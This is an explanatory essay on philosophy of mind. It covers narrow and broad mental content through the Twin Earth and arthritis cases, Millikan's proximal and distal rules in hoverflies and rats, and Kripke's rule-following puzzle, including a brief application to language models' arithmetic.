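# Proximal and Distal Rules, Narrow and Broad Content: What a System's Internal States Represent

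## What are content, intension and extension, and what makes content narrow or broad?

Mental content is what a mental state, such as a belief, a fear or a wish, represents. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining. Some philosophers hold that the thinker's internal make-up alone determines a state's content, in which case the content is *narrow*. Others hold that the thinker's surroundings or history also help determine it, in which case the content is *broad* (many writers say "wide"). A related debate is about whether an animal follows a *proximal rule*, which specifies how to respond to what reaches its senses, or a *distal rule*, which specifies how it should end up related to things further away. Both debates now also apply to artificial systems such as language models.

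### Content and error

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the content of a belief is the way it represents the world as being, and the belief is true if the world is that way and false otherwise. Content therefore gives a belief a *truth condition*, which the world has to meet for the belief to be true. The truth condition of the belief that there is milk in the fridge is that there is milk in the fridge.

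Now suppose a flatmate finished the milk during the night. The belief is false, but it is still about milk and the fridge, and it still explains why the person who holds it walks to the kitchen and not to the shop. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state represents things as being one way when they are another.

A theory of content has to allow for error, so what a state represents must be able to differ from what is there. On a theory where a state represents whatever caused it, no state could ever be wrong. If the sight of an empty carton on the shelf caused the belief about the milk, for example, the belief would be about an empty carton, and it would be true.

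### Extension and intension

The *extension* of a term is the set of things the term is true of. Much of the debate descends from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), which gives the example of "rabbit", whose extension is the set of all rabbits. Putnam adds that even this notion is heavily idealised, because a set either contains a thing or does not, while a word like "tree" has borderline cases.

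Two terms can have the same extension but different meanings. If every creature with a heart has kidneys, and every creature with kidneys has a heart, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension, but they don't mean the same thing. In a version of the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* takes from W. V. Quine, John can believe that all creatures with hearts have hearts without having any opinion on whether they all have kidneys. Swapping one term for another with the same extension can therefore turn a true report of what John believes into a false one.

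What the two terms do not share is their *intension*. In the standard sense, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* also uses, an intension is a function from possible worlds to extensions, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. For any world *w*:

- heart(*w*) = the set of things that have a heart in *w*
- kidney(*w*) = the set of things that have kidneys in *w*

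The two functions give the same set for the actual world. But in some possible world *v*, there is an animal that has a heart but no kidneys and clears its waste through some other organ, so heart(*v*) ≠ kidney(*v*). Two functions that differ for even one argument are different functions, so the terms differ in intension.

Whole sentences have extensions and intensions too. The extension of a sentence is its truth value, so its intension is a function from worlds to "true" or "false". For "there is milk in the fridge", the function gives "true" for exactly those worlds in which the fridge has milk in it, so it represents the sentence's truth condition mathematically.

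Putnam uses "intension" more loosely, for the concept that goes with a term, and two terms can share an intension in the possible-worlds sense but not in Putnam's. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. If a name picks out the same object in every possible world, as Saul Kripke argued, the two names have the same possible-worlds intension. Yet in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Ava believes that Hesperus is shining and does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she takes them for different planets. Intensions draw finer distinctions than extensions do, but describing someone's beliefs may require still finer ones. Intension, a logical feature of words and sentences, is different from *intentionality* with a "t", the power of a mental state to be about something.

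### Twin Earth

Putnam challenges a pair of assumptions that he finds in the tradition of Gottlob Frege. One is that grasping a term's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that meaning determines extension. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a term with the same extension.

Jealousy is a psychological state in the ordinary sense, but a person can be jealous of a rival only if the rival exists. Putnam calls such states psychological "in the wide sense". States "in the narrow sense" require nothing to exist besides the person who has them, and this is what traditional philosophers meant by psychological states.

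Putnam then imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except for one liquid. The liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long chemical formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ is indistinguishable from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". The year is 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

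Oscar lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, his exact double in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue, lives on Twin Earth. The only relevant difference between the planets is the liquid called "water", which is H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" therefore has H2O as its extension, while Twin Oscar's has XYZ. They share a psychological state, but the extensions differ, so the state alone does not determine the extension. Putnam keeps the assumption that meaning determines extension. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" and gives up the assumption that knowing a meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.

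The argument depends on the claim that "water" already applied only to H2O in 1750, when no speaker could have known this. Putnam defends the claim by describing how people introduce such words. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers have been calling "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the definition fails. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that can take a long time to answer. On this account, a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that later chemistry could expose without any change in the word's meaning. Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at samples, especially so long ago, would not have singled out the right liquid, and that Putnam had merely stipulated that it did.

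Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended his conclusion to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen water or heard of it, and his matching belief is about XYZ. Because their thoughts are about different substances, if each man is given a glass of XYZ and thinks "this is water", Oscar's thought is false and Twin Oscar's is true, although nothing inside them differs.

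### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam also gives an everyday example. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that he has the same concept of both. Still, when he uses the words, "elm" applies to elms and "beech" to beeches, because other speakers know the difference and he relies on them. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, bases a separate argument on this reliance on other people, and that argument is about thoughts from the start.

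Burge describes a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The patient believes he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

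Next Burge imagines that the same man had lived in a different community. His body goes through the same physical events from birth until he first tells the doctor of his fear. He has the same diseases, pains and dispositions to respond to stimuli, and he hears and utters the same word forms at the same times. The difference is that doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen in this community also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so the word covers what he has in his thigh.

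In Burge's second situation, nobody around the man uses the word "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So, Burge argues, he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh or that his father had arthritis. His beliefs have different contents, and the one about his thigh may well be true. The man's internal history is the same in both situations, so the difference in content must come from his social surroundings.

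This conclusion applies more widely than Putnam's, because Burge runs similar arguments for sofas and contracts, which have no hidden chemistry for science to discover. In *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer objects that Putnam's slogan is misleading, since on Burge's view the twins' thoughts themselves differ. Meanings can be in the head even if facts outside it help make them the meanings they are, just as a man alone in a locked room can be an uncle only because of people outside it.

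### The duplicate test

Both stories compare a person with a *duplicate*, a system that has exactly the same internal properties but possibly a different environment. A content of a system's state is *narrow* if every possible duplicate of the system, whatever its environment, has a state with that same content. It is *broad* if some possible duplicate lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares narrow content to the shape of a penny, which any duplicate of the penny shares, even if the penny is in somebody's pocket and the duplicate is not.

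The test applies to contents, not states, so it leaves open whether one belief could have both a narrow content and a broad one. Its results also depend on which duplicates count as possible. Segal (2000), in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content*, counts only those that the laws of nature allow, which creates two problems for the original Twin Earth story. Human bodies consist largely of water, so a planet without H2O could not hold a duplicate of Oscar. Also, as Thomas Kuhn pointed out, nothing with a very different molecular structure could behave so much like water.

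A different example avoids both problems. Yellow topaz and citrine are different minerals that look alike to the naked eye. Gabriel Segal imagines one planet with only topaz and another with only citrine, where in 1750 the inhabitants of each planet call their stone "topaz". Two such planets are consistent with the laws of nature, and nobody's body contains either mineral.

### Three responses

Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert Wilson conclude from the cases that all or nearly all mental content is broad. Segal, Kent Bach and Tim Crane deny that the cases show this and hold that ordinary content is narrow. Segal makes an exception for thoughts such as "this ring is beautiful", where two duplicates are plainly thinking of different rings. Others hold that many states have both kinds of content. On this view, Oscar's belief and Twin Oscar's share a narrow content but differ in their broad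 content, though defenders of the view disagree about what the shared content is.

Segal objects to Putnam by appealing to concepts of kinds that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, and people in most cultures have explained illness by ghosts. They reasoned and acted with these concepts, although there were no samples to contribute to the content. Segal argues that if people can reason and act with a concept of a kind that has no samples, then the content of the concept of water does not depend on samples either. He also claims that Oscar's concept and Twin Oscar's each applied to both H2O and XYZ. Part of his evidence is that chemists came to count heavy water, D2O, as a variety of water, though nothing in earlier usage required them to.

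The argument from phlogiston is stronger than the one from heavy water. Heavy water makes it doubtful that pointing at samples settles every question about a word's extension, but XYZ could still lie clearly outside the extension of "water" even if D2O were a borderline case. The phlogiston argument, however, works only against people who think that such concepts have only broad content. The middle party can accept all of it, so Segal needs separate arguments against them.

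Segal replies to Burge that the patient lacks the concept of arthritis and has a different one, which Segal calls "tharthritis" because English has no word for it. The patient knows that his thigh is not a joint, so he would deny having an inflammation of the joints there, yet he affirms that he has arthritis there. Segal concludes that the patient must have two concepts, while the doctor, for whom "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" are synonyms, has one. Burge answers that even an expert can rationally doubt a definition, so an expert may also associate synonyms with different concepts.

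The patient accepts the doctor's correction, which supports Burge's view. If he had meant tharthritis, the doctor's remark would not have contradicted him, and he could have said so. Segal has to explain the patient's acceptance by saying that his concept remains the same mental item but changes its content during the conversation.

Much of this rests on readers' intuitions about imaginary people, and those intuitions vary. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich concluded in 2009 that intuitions about such cases are not enough to select the correct theory of reference. But the underlying question, whether what happens inside a system settles what its states are about, does not depend on Oscar or on English. It applies to an insect or a computer program as much as to a patient with a sore thigh.

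## How does a proximal rule differ from a distal rule?

Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot and dart after any female that passes. They also dart after pebbles, distant birds and barely visible midges. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the case from the biologists T. S. Collett and M. F. Land, who worked out how the male sets his course. She argues that he follows a proximal rule and a distal rule at once. The proximal rule governs his response to an image moving across his retina, and the distal rule is about catching a female. Millikan uses the fly as a simple model for a puzzle about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another, but the distinction is useful apart from that puzzle.

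### The rule about the image

A male that sees a female does not fly towards her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line, so that he is already moving her way when their paths meet. To aim well he would seem to need her distance and her speed, and his eye gives him neither directly. But females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about the same distance, 0.7 m. They cruise at about 8 m/s, and he himself accelerates at a steady 30 to 35 m/s². With those quantities fixed, the right course depends only on where the image is on his retina and how fast it is moving there:

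turn = θ − 0.1 × ω ± 180°

θ is the angle of the image from the centre of the retina, in degrees, and ω is its angular velocity, in degrees per second. For both, left and right have opposite signs. The 180° points him directly away from the target, and the middle term shifts his course towards the side the target is moving to.

In Millikan's example, the image is at 60° and moves at 100° per second. One tenth of 100 is 10, and 60 − 10 = 50. Subtracting 180 gives −130, so the male turns through 130°, to the side opposite the image. (Adding 180 instead gives 230° the other way round, which leaves him facing in the same direction.)

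The formula does not refer to females. According to Collett and Land, the male makes the same turn for a female, another male, a dried pea or a flying block of wood, as long as the image is the same. Millikan chose the example partly because a hoverfly is very unlikely to consult an inner statement of the formula. The male only needs a mechanism that works in conformity with it. *Understanding the mechanism of facilitation in hoverfly TSDNs*, which models neurons that are probably involved in pursuit, gives her some support. The simplest circuit that fits the data needs very few computational steps, which would suit fast decisions about pursuit. This is not evidence that the neurons compute this particular formula, but it does make an inner statement of the formula look unnecessary.

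### The rule about the female

Millikan states the distal rule as "If you see a female, catch it." Whether a male conforms to the proximal rule depends almost entirely on whether his eyes, nerves and muscles work properly. Conforming to the distal rule also depends on the wind, the female's size and speed, and perhaps whether she is willing.

A one-dimensional simplification, which is not in Millikan's paper, shows how the two can come apart. A female 0.7 m away flies straight at a hovering male at 8 m/s. Her image is at the centre of his retina and does not drift sideways, so θ and ω are both zero and the formula gives a turn of 180°. Suppose that he turns round instantly and flies directly away from her at 32.5 m/s², the middle of the measured range. After *t* seconds he has covered half of 32.5*t*², or 16.25*t*², metres and she has covered 8*t*. They meet when

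0.7 + 16.25*t*² = 8*t*

The smaller solution is about 0.11 seconds. By then he has flown about 21 cm and she has flown about 91 cm. (The larger solution, about 0.38 seconds, is when he would catch up with her if she had flown on past him.)

If the female flies at 4 m/s, she never reaches him, because the equation 0.7 + 16.25*t*² = 4*t* has no real solution. The gap between them shrinks to about 45 cm and then widens again as he picks up speed. For them to meet in this way, she must fly at no less than the square root of 2 × 32.5 × 0.7, or about 6.7 m/s.

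The position and sideways speed of the image are the same for both females, so the male makes the same turn, which follows the proximal rule both times but the distal rule only once. The calculation leaves out any later change of course. Real males can change course, but when a target reverses direction at the start of a chase, the male keeps to his original course for about 90 milliseconds.

Hoverflies conform to the distal rule by conforming to the proximal one. Millikan understands this connection historically. When ancestral males caught females, they had almost always begun with a turn that fitted the formula, so the usual explanation of their success has to include that turn. The connection holds even if some such turns did not end in a catch.

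### Biological purposes

Millikan holds that both rules are among the male's *biological purposes*. A biological purpose, which she also calls a proper function, is an effect that explains why past generations kept a mechanism and why it spread. *Naturalistic Reduction* (Yablo, 2011), a set of lecture notes, says that a thing has the purpose of doing something if it has a long line of ancestors that did it, and if those ancestors survived and passed the trait on because they did it. Earlier hearts both pumped blood and made a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts today, so only the pumping is a purpose.

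The hoverfly's turning mechanism has many effects too. Turning by the formula brought ancestral males to females, and catching females gave them descendants, so both effects are purposes of the mechanism. The sudden darting just as regularly makes males conspicuous to predators, but this effect is not a purpose because it did not help the mechanism spread.

A purpose in this sense does not depend on what an individual can do or has done. Turning by the formula is still one of a blind male's purposes, even though he cannot respond to an image, just as pumping is still one of a diseased heart's purposes. A male can also do what the rule specifies without exercising any ability. If a gust of wind spins him to the right heading, his movement fits the formula, but its explanation has nothing in common with the explanation of his ancestors' turns. Millikan calls this a biological accident. The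 movement would count as a competence only if it came about in the historically usual way, through his eyes, nerves and muscles.

Historically usual explanations also include the world outside the animal. *Normal conditions* are the external conditions under which a mechanism did what it was selected for. For the hoverfly, they include females of the usual size and speed and not too much wind. Normal conditions need not be frequent. They only had to hold often enough for a sufficient number of ancestors to succeed, and they may not hold now. A healthy male that misses a slow female has not malfunctioned, because his mechanism did its part but relies on females flying at the usual speed.

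For the same reason, an animal or organ can have a purpose it seldom achieves. Millikan compares the hoverfly with sperm. Hardly any sperm reach an ovum, but the tail is for reaching one, because only the sperm that got there passed on tails to later generations. Similarly, a male hoverfly may fail to catch most of the females he pursues, but catching them is still one of his purposes, because males became ancestors only by catching some.

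### The overkill rule

The male conforms much more reliably to what Millikan calls the "overkill rule" than to the distal rule. The overkill rule is to chase everything that flies past and covers about half a degree on the retina. An object 6 mm across covers half a degree at 0.7 m, and so does a bird 30 cm across at about 34 m. If an animal followed whichever rule best fit its behaviour, the male would be following the overkill rule rather than the distal one.

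Millikan denies that chasing birds or pebbles is a purpose of the mechanism. Ancestral male hoverflies chased many of both, but only the chases that ended with a female produced offspring, so only catching females helps explain why the mechanism still exists. A male chasing a bird is therefore exercising his competence in the proximal rule, but what he does is accidental with respect to the distal rule.

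The proximal rule relates a turn to an image and doesn't specify what the image is of. It is easy to confuse with the overkill rule. *Response to Kripke* (2020), a university handout on Millikan's paper, describes the proximal rule as intercepting any female-looking object, dried peas included, which is nearly the overkill rule. Males that conform to the proximal rule will chase peas when there are peas about, but ancestral males also turned by the formula in their successful chases, which didn't require peas. The handout also likens the proximal and distal rules to the proximate and ultimate causes of a trait, meaning the mechanism that produces it in a living animal and the advantage that made it spread. The comparison helps with the distal rule but is misleading about the proximal one, because a blind male lacks the working mechanism but still has the proximal rule as a standard that he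 fails to meet.

Speed, rather than indiscriminate chasing, seems to explain the males' success. One could object that chasing everything helped, since Collett and Land observe that selection favoured a speedy response over a careful look at the target. But a male that was just as fast and somehow ignored birds and pebbles would have caught at least as many females and wasted less energy, so the useless chases were only a by-product of speed. This reply relies on a judgement about which features of a successful ancestor explain its success. Yablo remarks that Millikan's whole approach rests on strong claims about what "really" explains reproductive success.

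Even if those claims hold, they show only that the proximal and distal rules are both purposes. Theories of content still differ on whether a state inside the fly is about the female or the moving image.

### What real hoverflies and houseflies chase

Later research complicates the biology. In *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023) filmed male hoverflies chasing black beads on a moving line inside a transparent one-metre cube. The males set off after beads, some of them stationary, at distances from about 6 to 91 cm, with images that covered half a degree to 22 degrees. The speed of a male's first turn was unrelated to the speed of the image, although outdoor work had found that the two were related.

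This is only weak evidence against the formula. The beads never went faster than 2 m/s, but males outdoors chase artificial targets moving at 5 to 12.5 m/s. The box held 18 flies, and the males accelerated far less than they do in the field. Thyselius and colleagues suggest that crowding and the lack of a territory may have changed the flies' behaviour.

Their observations of females are a bigger problem for the traditional story. Females in the box cruised at a median of 0.35 m/s, close to what biologists have measured outdoors, and even escaping females reach only about 1.5 m/s. In the simplified calculation above, a female at either speed would be far too slow for the male to meet by turning away. Males of this species often follow a female and wait for her to land before trying to mate. They also chase other males out of their territories, and a fast target may look like a rival.

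If so, "If you see a female, catch it" may not be the right distal rule, or not the only one. The male may have two separate purposes, to stay close to a female until she settles and to drive off intruders. If driving off rivals helped ancestral males to reproduce, then chasing another male is not a misfire, as it would be if the mechanism were only for catching females. All of these candidates are still distal rules, since they concern other flies and not images, so the distinction between proximal and distal rules still holds. But on Millikan's account, which candidate is right depends on what happened in the species' past, and we can't determine that by watching a present-day male chase a bead.

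The same question arises for the housefly, which Millikan cites as an animal that follows the hoverfly's distal rule by a different proximal one. Land and Collett (1974), in *Chasing Behaviour of Houseflies (Fannia canicularis)*, pointed a camera up at a lampshade around which male lesser houseflies were patrolling. A male gave chase when another fly came within 10 to 15 cm. He then kept turning towards it, and the further off his line of flight it was, the faster he turned:

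turning speed = 20 × angle to the target

If the target is 50° to the left, for example, he turns left at about 1,000° per second, after a delay of roughly 30 milliseconds. When the target is within about 35° of straight ahead, he responds mainly to the speed of its image and turns at about 0.7 times that speed.

The hoverfly makes one large turn away from the target to head it off, while the housefly makes continual small turns towards it. The two formulas are not interchangeable, but both can bring a male to a female. In Millikan's comparison, one person maps a city by walking the streets with a yardstick and another by working from aerial photographs, yet their maps can agree. Knowing an animal's proximal rule is therefore not enough to identify its distal rule, and animals with the same distal rule may respond to stimuli differently.

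We can be less sure how far the two flies share a distal rule. Almost all the chases Land and Collett filmed were between males. Females seldom entered the patrolled area, but males chased those that did and sometimes caught them, and the pair then flew joined to a nearby surface to mate. Chasing therefore helps males catch females, but that may not be the only reason the behavior was preserved.

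### Rules that an animal learns

Flies inherit their formulas, but a biological purpose need not be inborn. Millikan's main example is the rat. If a rat becomes ill within a few hours of eating something, it will afterwards refuse anything that tastes the same. The proximal rule is that if illness follows eating a substance, the rat is not to eat anything with that taste again. Following this rule is a means of following the distal rule, which is not to eat poison. The rat can detect a taste, which is a stimulus on its tongue, but it has no sense that detects poison as such.

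The evidence comes from John Garcia's laboratory. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats a taste, a light and a noise together whenever they licked a water spout. If a toxin or x-rays followed, the rats later avoided the taste but not the light and noise; an electric shock had the opposite effect. Garcia (1981) recounts a version with food pellets, in which illness made rats avoid the taste of a pellet but not its size, and shock did the opposite. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) also describes rats that came to avoid sweetened water although the injection that made them ill came 75 minutes after they drank it. A mechanism that connects tastes, but not sights or sounds, with illness hours later is what one would expect if it spread by keeping rats away from poison.

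But Millikan's wording of the rule is probably too broad. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice grape-flavoured water and, half an hour later, an injection that made them ill. Two days later, the mice for which the flavour had been new avoided it, while those that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to plain water. At least in mice, then, the rule applies only to unfamiliar flavours. This narrower rule also serves the distal end better, because a food that an animal has often eaten safely is unlikely to be what poisoned it.

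Suppose now that a rat eats soap and falls ill. The general rule, together with this fact about the rat's past, implies a more specific one:

- If illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again.
- This rat became ill after eating soap.
- So this rat is not to eat what tastes like soap.

Millikan calls the conclusion a *derived* rule, and following it is immediately one of the rat's biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. Selection acted on the general mechanism, and the purpose of avoiding soap comes from applying that mechanism to a new case. The hoverfly also has derived purposes, though only for a moment. When an image at 60° moves at 100° per second, he has the purpose of turning through 130°, even if no hoverfly has ever met exactly that image. The rat's nervous system, unlike the hoverfly's, has to change permanently for the rat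 to follow its rule.

Derived purposes can be very different from anything in an animal's natural life. Millikan's example is a circus poodle riding a bicycle. None of the poodle's ancestors rode one, but dogs have a general ability to learn skills that get them fed in whatever surroundings they are in. The poodle is using that ability when it rides, so balancing on the bicycle is one of its biological purposes, while making the audience laugh is accidental.

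A derived purpose in Millikan's sense can be useless or even harmful, because it comes from a general rule and not from its own record of success. The soap may have been harmless, and the rat may have caught an intestinal infection at about the same time. The general rule applies even to coincidences, so the rat still acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, although this does not protect it from poison. If it had eaten corn before the infection, it would have acquired the purpose of avoiding corn, even if corn was the only food around and the rat starved as a result. The proximal rule exists because conforming to it usually kept rats from poison, and it remains a rule for the rat even when conforming to it does not.

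People also learn this way. In the late 1970s, as American Scientist recounts, Ilene Bernstein and her collaborators gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy. The drugs made the children ill. The ice cream was harmless, but when they were offered it again later, they ate less of it than children who had not had it before chemotherapy.

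## Can dispositions alone settle which rule a system follows?

A *disposition* is what a system would do given a certain stimulus, whether or not it is supposed to do that. Healthy male hoverflies are disposed to dart after birds, but on Millikan's account they have no rule to chase birds. A simpler account would leave out purposes and evolutionary history and hold that a system follows whatever rule its dispositions fit. The best-known argument against this simpler account comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Millikan wrote her hoverfly paper to solve the puzzle it raises.

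### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, though it is usually higher.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

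The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what shows that a speaker's word "plus" stood for addition. In every sum she has worked out, both numbers were below 57, and for such numbers addition and the sceptic's alternative function give the same result. Her past answers therefore fit both functions equally well.

She might reply that she learned a method rather than a list of answers: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count the result. But the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining heaps of 57 or more. He can reinterpret any words she uses to explain "count" in the same way. Mental images don't help either, because an image of something green fits both the word "green" and Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green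 before a certain date and blue afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows a speaker perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find a fact that makes it true that she meant addition by "plus", the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same then holds for what she means by "plus" now, and for every other word.

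The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorses neither this argument nor the solution he finds in Wittgenstein. That "sceptical solution" accepts that the fact is missing, but people may still say that someone means plus as long as her answers agree with those of her community. A "straight solution" would find the missing fact.

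### What dispositions leave open

One obvious proposal is that a person's dispositions settle which rule she follows. Even before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, it may have been true that she would answer 125 and not 5. Kripke has two main objections to this proposal.

One problem is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in within a lifetime, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it matches addition for every pair of numbers she could take in and gives 5 for all the rest. Her dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

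The other objection is that dispositions include errors. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say he is wrong. But if Smith means whatever function his dispositions fit, he means one for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake. His dispositions to correct himself do not solve the problem, because people are also disposed to change right answers into wrong ones. Millikan says she often does this with long columns of figures.

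Kripke also imagines a symbol, \*, to which a person attaches no function. When asked for *m* \* *n*, she picks a number at random. If determinism is true, there is still a fact about which number she would pick for each pair, so her dispositions fix a function for \* just as they do for +. Yet none of her answers about \* could be right or wrong. So the fact that her dispositions fix a function doesn't establish what she should answer, which is what the sceptic wanted to know.

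Simon Blackburn tries to repair the proposal by pointing out that even a glass has dispositions that reach beyond anything that will happen to it. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person is likewise disposed to give the sums of enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian answers that a glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass, while a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Nobody would conclude that she has the potential to be world chess champion just because she would beat Magnus Carlsen if she had that brain.

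Jared Warren (2020) counts only the answers that a person gives reliably when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. He treats dispositions for very large sums as built up from simple ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could have all these dispositions and still mean a function like quus, in which case her reliable answers would be wrong. But this objection assumes that what she means could vary while her dispositions stayed the same, which Warren denies. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reports an objection by Andrea Guardo that does not need this assumption. A person's careless answers come from her dispositions as much as her careful ones do, so Warren needs a reason why only the careful ones fix what she means. He can't just say that the careless ones are mistakes, because his theory is supposed to explain what makes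 an answer a mistake.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, which learn words from finite text. Barman and colleagues argue that a finite record of use fits many rules, and that a model's dispositions do not settle which one it follows, since new cases may not follow the pattern of the training data. In one test, they gave models a step-by-step rule for adding two numbers and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but wrote correct steps for only 24 of those 90, and at 35 digits it got 39 right. The models tested were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, which made them much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Barman and colleagues accept that success on a finite test does not establish that a model has acquired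 the rule. People who mean addition by "plus" also make mistakes on 35-digit sums, so a model's errors do not establish that it lacks the rule.

### The quoverfly rule

Millikan agrees with Kripke that no set of dispositions amounts to a standard. She proposes that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it, and that a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. Not all of a person's purposes can come from stating them to herself, because each statement would need interpreting and the sceptic could raise the same doubt about the interpretation. The most basic purposes must therefore be unexpressed, and Millikan argues that they are biological, like the male hoverfly's purpose of turning according to his formula.

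The sceptic could make the same argument about the hoverfly, and Millikan supplies an example. Her *proximal quoverfly rule* matches the hoverfly's proximal rule, except that the male should do nothing if the image is moving in one particular direction at between 500° and 510° per second. For an image at 60° moving at 505° per second in that direction, the original formula gives 60 − 50.5 − 180 = −170.5, so the male should turn through 170.5°, whereas under the quoverfly rule he should stay as he is.

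If no female ever happened to approach a male in a way that produced such an image, the quoverfly rule fits every chase in history that ended in a catch. Suppose instead that hoverfly eyes have a blind spot for this range of speeds, so that every normal male ignores these images. The quoverfly rule then fits the males' dispositions better than the original formula does.

Millikan denies that the quoverfly rule is one of the male's purposes in either case. Ancestral males caught females because they turned by the formula, and the exemption for speeds between 500° and 510° never contributed to a catch. She compares this to a red, fur-lined coat, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. A male that keeps hovering while an image crosses his blind spot fails to do what his formula requires, even if every other male would fail in the same way.

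If this is right, it answers both of Kripke's objections. A whole species can be disposed to do something other than what its purposes require, so error is possible. A purpose can also cover cases that an individual could never manage. For example, a blind male hoverfly still has the purpose of turning by the formula. Similarly, a person's purpose of adding can cover numbers too long for any human brain.

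Millikan says much less about how people come to have the purpose of adding. Nobody is born with a rule for "plus". She supposes that people have a limited number of inborn mechanisms for learning and forming concepts, and that these mechanisms, applied to ordinary schooling, produce the purpose of adding. It would then be a derived purpose, like the rat's purpose of avoiding soap. She leaves it to psychologists to identify the human mechanisms. She expects a biological explanation because human intentions would otherwise be an accidental by-product of systems that evolved for some other purpose, and she asks what that other purpose could be.

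This indicates where to look for the missing fact, but it does not yet show that people mean plus and not quus. To show that, we would need to know why arithmetic has been useful. Plausibly, it has been useful because the sum of two numbers is how many things we get when we combine collections of those sizes. This is true of collections of every size, so an exemption for numbers above 57 would no more help explain why arithmetic is useful than the colour of the coat helps explain why it is warm.

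### Natural and gerrymandered rules

Millikan's argument requires the exemption to be an addition to a simpler rule, but whether it looks like one depends on the vocabulary. Let "quurn" mean to stay put when the image moves at between 500° and 510° per second, and otherwise to turn by the formula. The quoverfly rule is then just "quurn". The hoverfly's original rule becomes "quurn, unless the speed is between 500° and 510° per second, in which case turn by the formula", which is now the more complicated of the two.

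Millikan admits she is assuming that the exemption is objectively an addition. This assumption requires a real difference between natural properties, which figure in laws of nature, and gerrymandered ones such as being grue. She does not defend this difference, because her aim is to solve Kripke's paradox, not to justify common-sense ideas about what the world contains. She also separates Kripke's paradox from Goodman's, which is about how anyone could know which properties are natural. Kripke asks what it consists in for a person to mean "plus", whether or not anyone can find out.

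The assumption does not beg the question, because it does not take for granted that anybody means something definite. The geometry of interception is the same at 505° per second as at 495°, and would be even if nobody had ever meant anything. Kripke's sceptic never argues against laws of nature. He could go further and ask what Millikan means by "law" or "natural", but he could ask the same about the words of any theory, including those of his own argument.

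Once Millikan appeals to natural properties, it is less clear how much her account still needs evolution. David Lewis (1983) had already used naturalness to answer Kripke, without appealing to evolutionary history. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person assigns the most natural meanings consistent with the facts about her. Adding is more natural than quadding, so she means plus.

But naturalness only ranks the candidate rules. A falling stone moves according to a very natural law, yet it would not be breaking a rule if it moved differently. Lewis uses his theory of interpretation to explain why people have meanings and stones do not. Millikan uses history to explain why the hoverfly has any standard to meet, and she needs naturalness only to say which standard it is.

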